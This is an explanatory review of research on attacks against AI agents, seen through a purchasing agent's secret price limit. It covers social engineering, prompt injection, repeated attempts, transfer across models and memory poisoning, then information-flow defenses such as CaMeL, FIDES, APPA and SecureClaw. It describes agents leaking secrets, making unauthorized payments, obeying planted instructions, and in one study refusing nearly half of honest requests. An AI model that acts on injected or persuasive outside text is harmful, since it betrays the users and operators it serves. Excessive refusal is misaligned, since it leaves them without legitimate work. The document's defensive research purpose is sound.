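*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulation where each managed more than 30 applications for a fictional user, including a bank account, email and a password manager. The attacker, GPT-5.4, could only send messages from outside, posing as, for example, a relative or colleague. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorized payment or gave away sensitive information such as a password. People designed the 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists.

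These attacks worked far more often than the simulated scams. On the Chinese tasks, the success rate ranged from 16.9 percent against GPT-6 to 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and averaged about 54 percent over 11 models. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 percent. A model's resistance in one language did not reliably predict its resistance in the other. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 18.1 percent of the Chinese tasks and 43.1 percent of the English ones. In workplace tasks, the closest to a purchasing agent's job, the average success rate was 31.7 percent in Chinese and 65 percent in English.

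If GPT-6's rate applied to the manufacturer's agent and conversations were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one of ten hostile conversations succeeded. A limit of ten would then be nearly useless, although it looked strict when one contact in 1,000 succeeded.

Several factors could explain why these results differ from Yuan and colleagues'. The attackers in SEA often knew personal facts about the user and followed a plan written by people, which usually led from a small request to larger ones. Conversations could run more than 40 rounds, but He and colleagues did not vary length separately. Their two harder levels had plans with five to eight steps instead of one to three, gave the attacker more information and prevented the agent from checking the story with anyone reliable. The attackers' success rate rose sharply at the first of these levels. He and colleagues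 attribute the rise to the loss of verification, but the longer plans could also explain some of it, especially since agents rarely verified anything. On the Chinese tasks, they checked only about 14.5 percent of the claims they had reason to check.

Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped some agents a lot. With them, GPT-5.4 failed in 0.6 percent of the Chinese tasks and 16.3 percent of the English ones, but those rates rose to 45 and 70.6 percent when the attacker combined persuasion with prompt injection. In a separate test with honest requests from real contacts, GPT-5.4 refused 45 percent without the instructions and 55 percent with them, which is too many for a purchasing agent to be practical.

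Adding prompt injection instead lowered Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate on the Chinese tasks from 35 to 15.6 percent, apparently because the injected instructions alerted the model to the attack. An operator therefore can't infer resistance to persuasion from a test of prompt injection, or vice versa.

### Appeals to an earlier agreement

Agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, studied an agent that was preparing a briefing with help from other agents. Its user had authorized it to draft the briefing but not to release it, and a hostile agent proposed releasing it. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, played every role in the 1,260 episodes.

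In 60 matched pairs, the agent had agreed earlier to help with the briefing, and the hostile agent later made the same proposal in both versions. In one version, it also cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead. Citing the agreement raised the number of unauthorized release requests from 26 of 60 (43.3 percent) to 58 of 60 (96.7 percent). Commitment was also the strongest principle in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

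The other agent's claim to be in charge had no measurable effect. But without approval, the agent requested the release in all 60 cases, with or without this claim, so the rate could not go any higher. In a separate comparison, a sender that adapted to the agent's replies and one with a fixed message both succeeded in all 30 cases.

The agent made an unauthorized request in all 60 episodes with no earlier exchange, more often than when its history included a limited agreement, so more conversation didn't always mean more risk. That agreement included a promise to have the evidence checked, which may have made the agent more careful until the hostile agent used it as an argument. Starting each negotiation with an empty context would remove real agreements that a supplier could exploit, but the supplier could still invent one.

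The agent's briefings were accurate in both versions of the commitment test, so a manager who checked only the quality of the work would not have noticed the problem. Confirming the sender's identity didn't help, because every sender in the experiment was who it claimed to be. In a further test of defenses, showing the agent where each report came from raised the rate of unauthorized requests from 47.5 to 76.25 percent. Giving it validated evidence and telling it to check both that evidence and its own permissions reduced the rate to 15 percent. Software outside the model enforced the real permissions throughout, so an unauthorized request could not take effect.

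### Hidden instructions and repeated attempts

Prompt injection is easier to repeat than a long conversation. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, measured how much repetition raises the success rate. The center tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks. Five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent.

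Success rates differed widely between tasks, which the average does not show. File theft had a low success rate, but it required the agent to carry out several steps, including deleting the evidence and sending a ransom demand. Leaking a maximum price takes one short message, so the low rate for file theft gives the manufacturer little reassurance.

Developers have since begun to publish success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the test reports they release with new models. The table combines some of those figures with results from other tests, several of which appeared earlier with the formula for repeated contacts.

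| Model and setting | First attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five office tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
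| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Sonnet 5, 1,024 tasks | – | 31% within 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by copies of itself, outside defenses off | – | 13% within 150, 34% with the full budget | Kurakin and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed in most cases when it operated a screen. An operator who looked up only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk for an agent that uses a browser. The purchasing agent mostly reads email and attachments, which neither test covers.

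### What counts as a success

In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages probably understate the risk to an operator's secrets in two respects.

The overall success rate of about 3.2 percent counts every attempt, however poor. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before submitting it for judging, and 12.8 percent of submissions succeeded. A supplier who practiced on a private copy of the agent could be just as selective.

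In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the harmful action for it to count toward the published rate. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 23.7 percent of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2 percent of attempts, four times the published rate. Concealment matters if a user could still reverse the damage, but a supplier that has learned the maximum price can use it even if the agent immediately tells the manager.

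In other ways the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants had inside information, and most of the models ran with reasoning turned off. In later tests, Kimi K2 failed against 35 percent of a set of known attacks without reasoning and 30 percent with it, so reasoning seems to help a little, at least for that model.

Over about 12,000 attempts, the contest's attackers together beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The purchasing agent's risk may depend mostly on whether its job resembles one of the 13 scenarios where Claude lost.

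More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a difficult science test correlated weakly with failure rates, and with only 13 models, the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on that test but had failure rates of 8.5 and 4.8 percent. Within the Claude family, however, the larger models resisted better.

### Are newer models more resistant?

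Anthropic's models improved on most published tests during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate of 0.1 percent for a single attempt and close to zero after 100. The figures are from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest, with the UK AI Security Institute. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the same system card, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

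The test that produced the 0.41 percent figure allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If that figure is the success rate per attempt, and it is the same in every scenario, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the risk after 200 attempts is 0.41 percent. An operator comparing published rates needs to know which of the two each rate measures.

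Progress has not been steady. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It also criticized Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Simula's and Anthropic's accounts may be compatible. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests, so the model could be better than one predecessor and worse than the other.

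In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it also reported that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions and refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next generation in November, so these results no longer describe the company's newest models.

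Sending identical attacks to each generation of a model gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the contest, and 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favors the newer model, because some of the attacks were developed against the older one and none against the newer one, but that can't explain the whole difference. The collection includes at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, about 36 percent of the others must have worked on it too.

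### Attacks that carry over to other models

The same rerun produced the earlier finding that attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, often carry over to weaker models but not the reverse. Attacks developed against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 carried over at intermediate rates. Each of these three sets succeeded more than 10 percent of the time on every other model except Opus, where the rate was 1 to 5 percent.

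CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks that work on many models may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, hiding which model the purchasing agent uses gives only limited protection, because a supplier could practice its attacks on another model.

The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the contest suggests. Only 44 attacks in the collection had beaten Opus, and a small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of all successes. Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it to others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they naturally are.

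Attacks can also carry over from one task to another. In its 2025 tests, CAISI developed attacks using only some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. The attacks also worked on other tasks there and in simulated travel, banking and chat environments. Keeping the purchasing agent's instructions and tools confidential may therefore slow an attacker less than the manufacturer hopes.

### Why a low rate is an estimate

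The same CAISI experiment is the clearest example of how misleading a low attack success rate can be. The strongest attack already in the test collection succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the same model, and the best of them succeeded 81 percent of the time. An operator relying on the first figure would have underestimated the risk from a capable attacker by a factor of about seven.

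He and colleagues found a similar gap for persuasion. On Qwen3-8B, 84.3 percent of the scams designed by people worked, compared with 31.3 percent of the best set designed by language models. The models' plans included requests for implausible sums too early or false claims about the user. A company that tests its agent only with automatically generated scams could therefore get a reassuring result because the scams were bad.

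Testing a defense raises the same problem, since an attacker who knows about the defense can look for ways around it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper, found that attackers defeated most of the published defenses it tested when they adapted to each one.

The success rate in a test is closer to the minimum than the maximum that real attackers could achieve. If testers succeed in 17 percent of conversations, an attacker with the same skill and access can expect to do about as well, and a better one may do better. Low rates still help in comparing two models under the same attacks or finding the settings in which an agent is weakest, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a supplier can safely send the agent 50 messages.

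The manufacturer would learn more from testing its own agent. None of the persuasion experiments had an agent bargain with someone trying to discover its maximum price, and none varied the length of the conversation while keeping everything else the same. The manufacturer could do both by giving copies of its agent different maximum prices, having skilled negotiators exchange 5, 20 or 50 messages with each copy, and then asking the negotiators to guess that copy's maximum.

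## Tests of agent designs that keep secrets away from untrusted input

An operator who can't trust a measured success rate can try to build an agent whose secrets stay safe even when an attack on the model succeeds. Since 2024, researchers have tested several such designs, which apply the gateway, labels and sanitizers of information-flow theory. A design can prevent every leak by blocking everything, so a test is informative only if it also measures how much work the agent still gets done.

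### Giving the agent only what the task needs

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied personal assistants that hold a user's data and deal with outsiders on the user's behalf. Their attack, context hijacking, invents a situation in which sharing the data would be appropriate. In one example, a restaurant taking a booking tells the agent that aliens have invaded and that it must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. This sometimes worked. The researchers argue that such attacks are harder to resist than requests for something a model must never reveal, because nearly all personal data is appropriate to share with somebody.

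One design uses two models. Before any contact with the outsider, a model called the minimizer reads the user's task and data and selects the items the task calls for. A second model, which has only those items, then talks to the outsider. Nothing the outsider writes reaches the minimizer, so the outsider can't influence the selection. If the outsider asks for something else, the request goes to the user, who can approve that one item.

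The researchers tested this on 20 invented people, each with 26 facts such as medications and hobbies, in tasks like booking a table or seeing a doctor. When asked ordinary questions, an agent running on Gemini Ultra with access to the whole profile protected 94 percent of the data it should have withheld. That fell to 45 percent when the outsider asked a single hijacking question. With the minimizer, a language model that selects the data a task needs, the agent protected 97 percent under the same attack but was slightly less useful. The minimizer can still misjudge what a task needs, and 26 labeled facts are much easier to sort than a company's mailbox.

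For the manufacturer, the minimizer would read the order for motors, give the agent the motor price limit and the old motor contracts, and withhold the other 99 prices. A supplier who completely manipulated the agent could then learn the $50 limit but nothing about bearings. The agent receives only what a model decides it needs to know, so this design can't protect information the task requires.

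Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, propose a system that could redact, summarize or paraphrase an item as well as release or withhold it. In their example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets figures and client names, while a junior analyst gets a general overview. The manufacturer could similarly give its agent a few opening offers instead of the real limit. The paper contains no experiments. The proposed system would also judge the requester's intent, so it would have to process what the requester writes and would lose the isolation that protected the minimizer.

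### A planner that never reads outside text

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. One model, the planner, has tools but reads only the user's instructions. Another, the quarantined reader, reads outside text but has no tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants three emails summarized and the summary sent to someone on the chat service Slack. The planner uses the mail program to fetch the emails, and software stores them under a name without showing them to the planner. The planner then has the reader summarize the emails stored under that name, and uses the chat program to send the result. A hidden instruction in an email could distort the summary but not change the recipient.

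The purchasing agent's planner could work the same way. It would collect six quotes, have the reader extract a price and delivery time from each, drop any above $50 and order the cheapest of the rest. Ordinary software would compare the prices. The reader would see any instruction a supplier had hidden in its quote, but it wouldn't have access to the $50 limit and couldn't send messages to anyone. At worst, it would report a false price or delivery time.

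CaMeL, a 2025 design, has the model write its whole plan as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to use standard methods to analyze where the data would go, and to compare the plan with what the user asked for.

An agent can't plan every task in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the agent finds, as when a user asks it to do everything on today's to-do list. The purchasing planner would face the same problem if a supplier replied that the motor was out of production but that a newer model might fit, because somebody would have to read the reply to know what to do next.

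Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, measured how much less work agents complete under this kind of design. They ran the released version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools, using 629 tasks with an attack and 97 without. The table also includes Progent, which checks an agent's actions against permission rules, and Ma and Schmid's own system, SecureClaw.

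| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. Ma and Schmid had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup and were comparing it with their own system, so CaMeL's designers might get better results from it. Still, one would expect a planner that can't read the material it works on to complete fewer tasks.

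### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, tries to recover some of that work. It labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model applies two rules. The agent can take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and it can send information only to people allowed to read it.

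If the planner read every result, its context would soon have labels that forbade almost any action. FIDES therefore hides the results that would make those labels more restrictive and shows the planner the rest. If the planner needs information from a hidden result, it can query an isolated model whose output must follow a fixed format, such as yes or no. The format becomes part of the label, so a policy can allow one untrusted bit where it would block free text.

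In the purchasing agent, FIDES would hide both the price file and the quotes from the planner. The planner could have the isolated model check whether a quote was within the limit, and place the order if the answer was yes. But a hidden instruction in the supplier's text could change the answer from no to yes, and that single bit would be enough to make the manufacturer pay $60. It would be safer to have the isolated model extract the quoted price and let ordinary code compare it with the limit.

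FIDES provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It blocks direct flows of data, but an outsider who can see which actions the agent takes might still infer something about the secrets. Costa and colleagues judged that preventing this would require banning nearly every outward action once the agent had read a secret.

On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when it had suitable policies. With the policies switched off, some attacks succeeded against every planner, including FIDES, so the protection came from the policies. When both planners enforced the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with o1, a model trained to reason. Without enforcement, FIDES completed 6.3 percent fewer tasks than the basic planner because of its added mechanisms.

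AgentDojo no longer distinguishes good defenses from bad ones on current models. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna without any defense in 160 AgentDojo office episodes, and the model never followed the injected instructions, so any defense would have scored perfectly. The benchmark's tasks also tend to end with a single action after the agent has read something, so they don't test whether the agent can keep working after its labels tighten.

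APPA is meant for agents that have to keep working, so when its software refuses an action, it lists the ways forward. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that exact call, or pass the data through an approved filter, such as one that removes personal details. The agent can also do risky reading in a branch, a temporary copy of itself that returns only a few fixed fields before the software discards the copy's transcript.

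The purchasing agent would open each supplier's quote in a branch and get back a price and a number of days. The branch starts with a copy of the main agent's context, which may include the $50 figure, but it also inherits the labels that forbid sending that figure to a supplier. Like the quarantined reader, the branch can still return a false price.

Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES that they set up themselves. One used only labels and blocking, and the other added hidden results and the isolated model. They ran three models on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. Half of the runs had a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in documents. The table combines the results for all models and prompts.

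| System | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks that succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90% | 33% | 91% | 33% |
| FIDES, labels and blocking | 66% | 14% | 41% | 32% |
| FIDES, all features | 47% | 9% | 41% | 31% |
| APPA | 71% | 0% | 89% | 0% |

APPA's zero covers 1,320 episodes, but these repeat the same 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

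The Bench-Corp results don't fairly measure the FIDES design. Both FIDES configurations let through almost as many attacks as no defense, because the policies written for them lacked some of the rules that the scenarios tested, such as exactly who may receive a document or that a message may be sent only once. Bench-Corp was also built around the problems APPA solves. AgentThreatBench is a better comparison, and there APPA failed about a fifth of the tasks that an undefended agent completed. Some of those failures came from the scoring, which marked correct answers wrong if they lacked an exact phrase.

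Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal uses only three levels: protected records at the top, the agent's working memory in the middle, and outside destinations at the bottom. Software intercepts every outgoing call. It lets through messages to trusted recipients, blocks those to banned ones, and has an isolated model check anything going to an unknown recipient.

The researchers compared FlowSeal with the written consent procedure described earlier. When invited to fill in a shared document, the agent leaked 52.2 percent of the sensitive items under the written procedure and 0.5 percent under FlowSeal. When asked to clean up a page of true and false statements, it leaked 75.6 percent and 2.3 percent. In a third attack, an email asked the agent to reply only "completed," while a shared page asked for the details. FlowSeal reduced the leak rate for this attack from 43.8 to 2.2 percent. The agent completed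 72.4 percent of harmless tasks under FlowSeal, compared with 44.7 percent under the written procedure and 75.9 percent under the most useful of the other defenses. Compared with no defense, FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from about 9 cents to 11 cents and increased the delay by 37 percent.

Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, which they left to other defenses. They found that their results depended almost entirely on the isolated checker. When they replaced it with one that always blocked, the agent completed no harmless tasks, and with one that always approved, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9 percent.

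### Secrets the model handles only by reference

SecureClaw, which appeared in the AgentDojo comparison, tries to keep the secret out of the model's context. When the agent opens a protected file, a gateway stores the contents and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary. The agent can pass the reference around and ask to send the file to someone, but it can't use the reference to read the file. A policy engine approves or refuses each request, and a separate program, the executor, swaps the reference for the real contents only if the request exactly matches the approved one.

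With this design, the purchasing agent could forward the price file to the finance office without seeing the $50 limit, unless the gateway's summary of the file included it. In Ma and Schmid's example, the summary of an invoice gives the vendor, the amount and the due date. A similar summary of the price file would put the limit in the agent's context.

One test measured how much these summaries give away, using 122 pairs of documents that differed in one sensitive detail. In 35 pairs, the summaries of the two documents differed. The summaries never revealed a change of email address or account number, because the gateway replaces those with placeholders, but they always revealed a change near the start of the free text or in a subject line.

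Two further benchmarks show why it helps to control what the model sees as well as what it does. In Agent Security Bench, attackers try to make the agent take harmful actions. They succeeded in 91.7 percent of 2,000 cases against an undefended GPT-4o mini and in none against SecureClaw, which still completed 88.9 percent of the tasks. Faramesh, a system that only controls actions, also stopped every attack. AgentLeak measures whether private data escapes through answers, messages between agents or shared memory. Faramesh leaked data in 94 percent of its 496 attacked cases, the same rate as with no defense, while SecureClaw leaked data in 3.2 percent. Once a model has read a secret, blocking its actions doesn't stop it from repeating the secret to another agent.

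The policy check added about 15 milliseconds, negligible next to the half second or more a model takes to respond. Marking the right data is harder. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway randomly miss 1 percent of the protected fields, data leaked in 3.6 percent of attacked cases. When it missed 20 percent, data leaked in 17.1 percent. Wrongly protecting up to 20 percent of harmless fields hardly affected the agent's work. The manufacturer should therefore protect an old contract if it isn't sure whether the contract reveals its limits.

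Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do something similar with a programming language. Their agent acts by writing short programs in Scala. Each secret arrives in a "Classified" wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that could take the secret out. A program may calculate with the secret as long as the calculation has no other effect, such as writing a file or sending a message, and the result stays wrapped. If the agent tries to print a wrapped value, the user sees the value on a separate screen and the agent sees asterisks. A trusted local model can summarize a wrapped document, but the summary is also wrapped.

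One test used 131 attempts to extract secrets from a software project. Most were injections hidden in files, and 11 were requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as an authority. With wrapping, neither of the two models leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in response to two of the 11 requests and none of the injections, while MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in response to eight requests and three injections. Wrapping didn't reduce the work done. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of its tasks with wrapping and 83.3 percent without it, possibly because the unwrapped model spent longer on each task and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

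Having agents write programs instead of calling tools also did little harm to performance. Three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer service, and one model solved 41.7 percent of a set of real software bugs, compared with 43.3 percent when calling tools. The compiler rejected at most about 8 percent of the programs, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two tries. The guarantee doesn't cover timing or outside programs that the agent is allowed to start.

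Odersky and colleagues argue that systems such as CaMeL, which track labels while a program runs, lose those labels once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. Their own agent avoids this only because it never sees the value. A purchasing agent built this way could compare six quotes with the $50 but couldn't see which ones passed, so it would have to show the result to the manager or hand it to a trusted ordering program that accepts wrapped values.

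### Bargaining needs the secret and the outsider together

An agent using any of these designs can buy a motor at a quoted price. Bargaining is harder because a good counteroffer, such as $43 in response to a quote of $47, depends on both the limit and what the supplier has just written.

The AirGapAgent can do this freely because its second model has the limit and reads the supplier's mail, but that also means it can't protect the limit from that supplier. FIDES would block the offer if it derived from the $50, unless the manufacturer wrote an exception. FlowSeal's checker has instructions to block anything derived from a protected record, so it should block the offer too. The manager could authorize the supplier to receive the record, but that would let the supplier receive the $50 figure itself. With typed values, the offer would stay wrapped and never reach the supplier.

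Designers respond with narrow declassification, which releases only a small, fixed kind of answer. FIDES can release a yes or a no, and APPA can restrict a branch to a number or a choice from a list. This works well for incoming information, because a branch that can return only a price and a delivery time cannot pass on an instruction. For outgoing information, the format restricts what each answer reveals but not the total, so a supplier can find the limit with only seven yes-or-no answers. The policies in these systems mostly check one action at a time, though APPA can consult a log of past actions, which an operator could use to cap the number of replies to each supplier.

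A better solution is to change the task, for example by having the manager fix the series of offers in advance. A quarantined reader could sort each reply into "accepted," "refused" or a new price, and a simple program could send the next offer. That protects the limit, but a supplier who offers a five-year warranty gets the same $43 as one who offers nothing extra. This is probably a small loss when buying a standard motor, but it could defeat the purpose of negotiating over a custom machine, where the parties have to settle the specification and the price together.

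The benchmarks provide little evidence of how large this loss is. Bench-Corp includes a wire transfer, a contract email and a vendor's request for changes, but no bargaining. A manufacturer could measure the loss by having the same suppliers negotiate with a separated agent and an ordinary one, then comparing both the prices paid and the secrets leaked.

### Blocked agents that can recover

Kravchenko and colleagues proved that once accumulated labels block an action in their system, no further reading can unblock it. They say the agent should either do the reading somewhere else or get a specific exception.

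There is fairly good evidence that recovery features help agents complete more tasks without letting attacks succeed. Running on GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88 percent of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5 percent when the researchers removed branches and 35 percent when they removed the list of remedies instead. No attack succeeded in any version. Ma and Schmid found the same with a simpler feature, in which a refusal comes with a safe suggestion such as saving a draft. It raised the share of tasks completed from 70 to 86 percent in a sample of 50 from Agent Security Bench, and from 40 to 67 percent in a sample of 30 based on AgentLeak.

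Both experiments used tasks that could be completed in a permitted way. If the only useful next step is to tell a supplier something that depends on the secret, the only remedy a list can include is an exception, and somebody has to decide whether to grant it.

### Approval by habit

In most of these systems, a person can make that decision. AirGapAgent refers unexpected requests to its user, SecureClaw can require confirmation of risky actions, and APPA can send a single call to a manager for approval. But Costa and colleagues and Odersky and colleagues cite approval fatigue as a reason to want automatic rules, and the human reviewers of coding commands mentioned earlier became less careful as the requests piled up.

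None of the tests of SecureClaw, APPA or FlowSeal measured how well real people decide whether to approve requests. Ma and Schmid's software automatically confirmed any action the policy had already allowed. The agent never needed these confirmations on AgentDojo, but on AgentLeak they released final answers, and Ma and Schmid could not determine how much of the completed work depended on them. In FlowSeal's main tests, the simulated data owners ignored every request, and in a separate test they had instructions to agree. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work.

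The tests do support the narrower claim that the software carries out exactly what someone approved. In SecureClaw, an approval covers one recipient, one channel and one version of the content, and it works only once. A manager who carelessly approves an email to a supplier has therefore approved only that email. Ma and Schmid tried 25 ways to get around these limits, such as changing the recipient after approval or reusing an old approval. The executor blocked all 25 and allowed the four legitimate requests they included as a check.

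When the data owners were willing to agree, agents under FlowSeal completed only 32.7 percent of the legitimate disclosures, compared with 61 to 87 percent under the other defenses, mainly because they asked for consent less often. A low number of consent requests may therefore mean that an agent is leaving work undone.

APPA allows a fixed rule to grant exceptions in place of a person, so the manufacturer's gateway could automatically approve any offer on the manager's list and forward only the other messages to the manager. If the agents sent 200 messages a day and 190 were offers on the list, the manager would have ten to read.

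## Experiments on agents with memory and agents that work together

Most tests of these designs gave an agent one task and ended when it finished. The agent's lack of memory between tasks is an advantage in that setting, because a supplier who has spent 40 messages building an understanding with one instance has to start again with the next.

Operators often give up this advantage for convenience. An agent with persistent memory doesn't have to ask every month where to send an invoice, and an agent on a long task has to summarize its earlier work when its context fills up. Stored memories and summaries both carry outsiders' text into later work after the original email has left the context, but a contact limit would count that email only once.

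### Persistent memory as prolonged contact

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long one hostile text keeps influencing an agent. The agents worked through series of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or chat tasks. Each task began with an empty context, plus whatever one of five memory systems retrieved from earlier tasks. The researchers added a hostile instruction to a single tool result during the first task and did not intervene again. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with instructions that another model had refined in practice runs.

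| Memory system | Agent obeyed during the first task | Later tasks where memory returned the instruction | Later tasks where the agent obeyed | Series with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | 25% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Letta | 26% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 31% | 9% | 30% |

With Graphiti, a test that stopped after the first task would have measured a 4 percent success rate, but the attack later succeeded in 30 percent of the series of tasks. Unrefined instructions did worse, later succeeding in 15 to 46 percent of the series.

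The memory system also often created new copies of the instruction by saving a record of what an agent had done when it obeyed. Later tasks retrieved these records too. Depending on the system, 37 to 63 percent of the tasks that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting the original note would not have removed them.

Other memories can make agents less likely to follow the instruction. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the types of task, agents obeyed in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and with Letta they never did. But with Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45 percent of the series. The risk accumulates over later tasks as it does over repeated contacts, even though the attacker made contact only once. A purchasing agent's gateway should therefore count a contact each time the agent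 retrieves a note based on a supplier's text.

Commercial assistants have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues (2026) used outside content to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about their users. They found that defenses written into the prompt worked inconsistently.

### Origin labels, expiry and renewed approval

The obvious remedy is to record where each memory came from and have software control what the agent may do with it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this on a simulated back-office assistant that remembers companies' payout accounts and billing contacts over 60 sessions. The test exposed each of six models to 150 planted items, such as a false account number in a supplier's email.

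With no defense, planted items later caused a wrong action in 2 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Much of the difference came from what each model saved to memory. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12 percent of the documents that bluntly told them to ignore earlier settings, but from 53 percent of those that plainly stated a false fact.

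When the models saw a label marking a memory as untrusted, the success rate fell to 0 or 1 percent for four of them, but it was still 15 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent for Llama. Motwani then had software enforce the labels. The agent could no longer use an untrusted memory to start a payment or send data unless the user saw the value and its source and approved it. After approval, the value counted as the user's own. Unapproved notes from outside expired after 20 sessions. No planted item succeeded against five of the models. Against Llama, 5 percent succeeded, all because the simulated user wrongly approved one prompt in ten. When the user approved half of the bad prompts, Llama's rate rose to 15 percent.

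With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests completed without the user's help from between 89 and 100 percent to 86 percent. The user had to answer one question for each outside fact the agent relied on, however often the agent used it later. A manufacturer with six regular suppliers would probably find that acceptable. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, while a real manager might confirm a false bank account by checking it against the email it came from.

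Memory systems also merge notes on the same topic. When the software showed labels but didn't enforce them, merging the user's statement with a supplier's note produced a single untrusted note, so careful models asked the user again. Of the 155 questions that Gemini 3.8 Flash asked or caused, 80 concerned something the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart solved this. Expiry caused a different problem, because it also removed genuine supplier details that the agent later needed.

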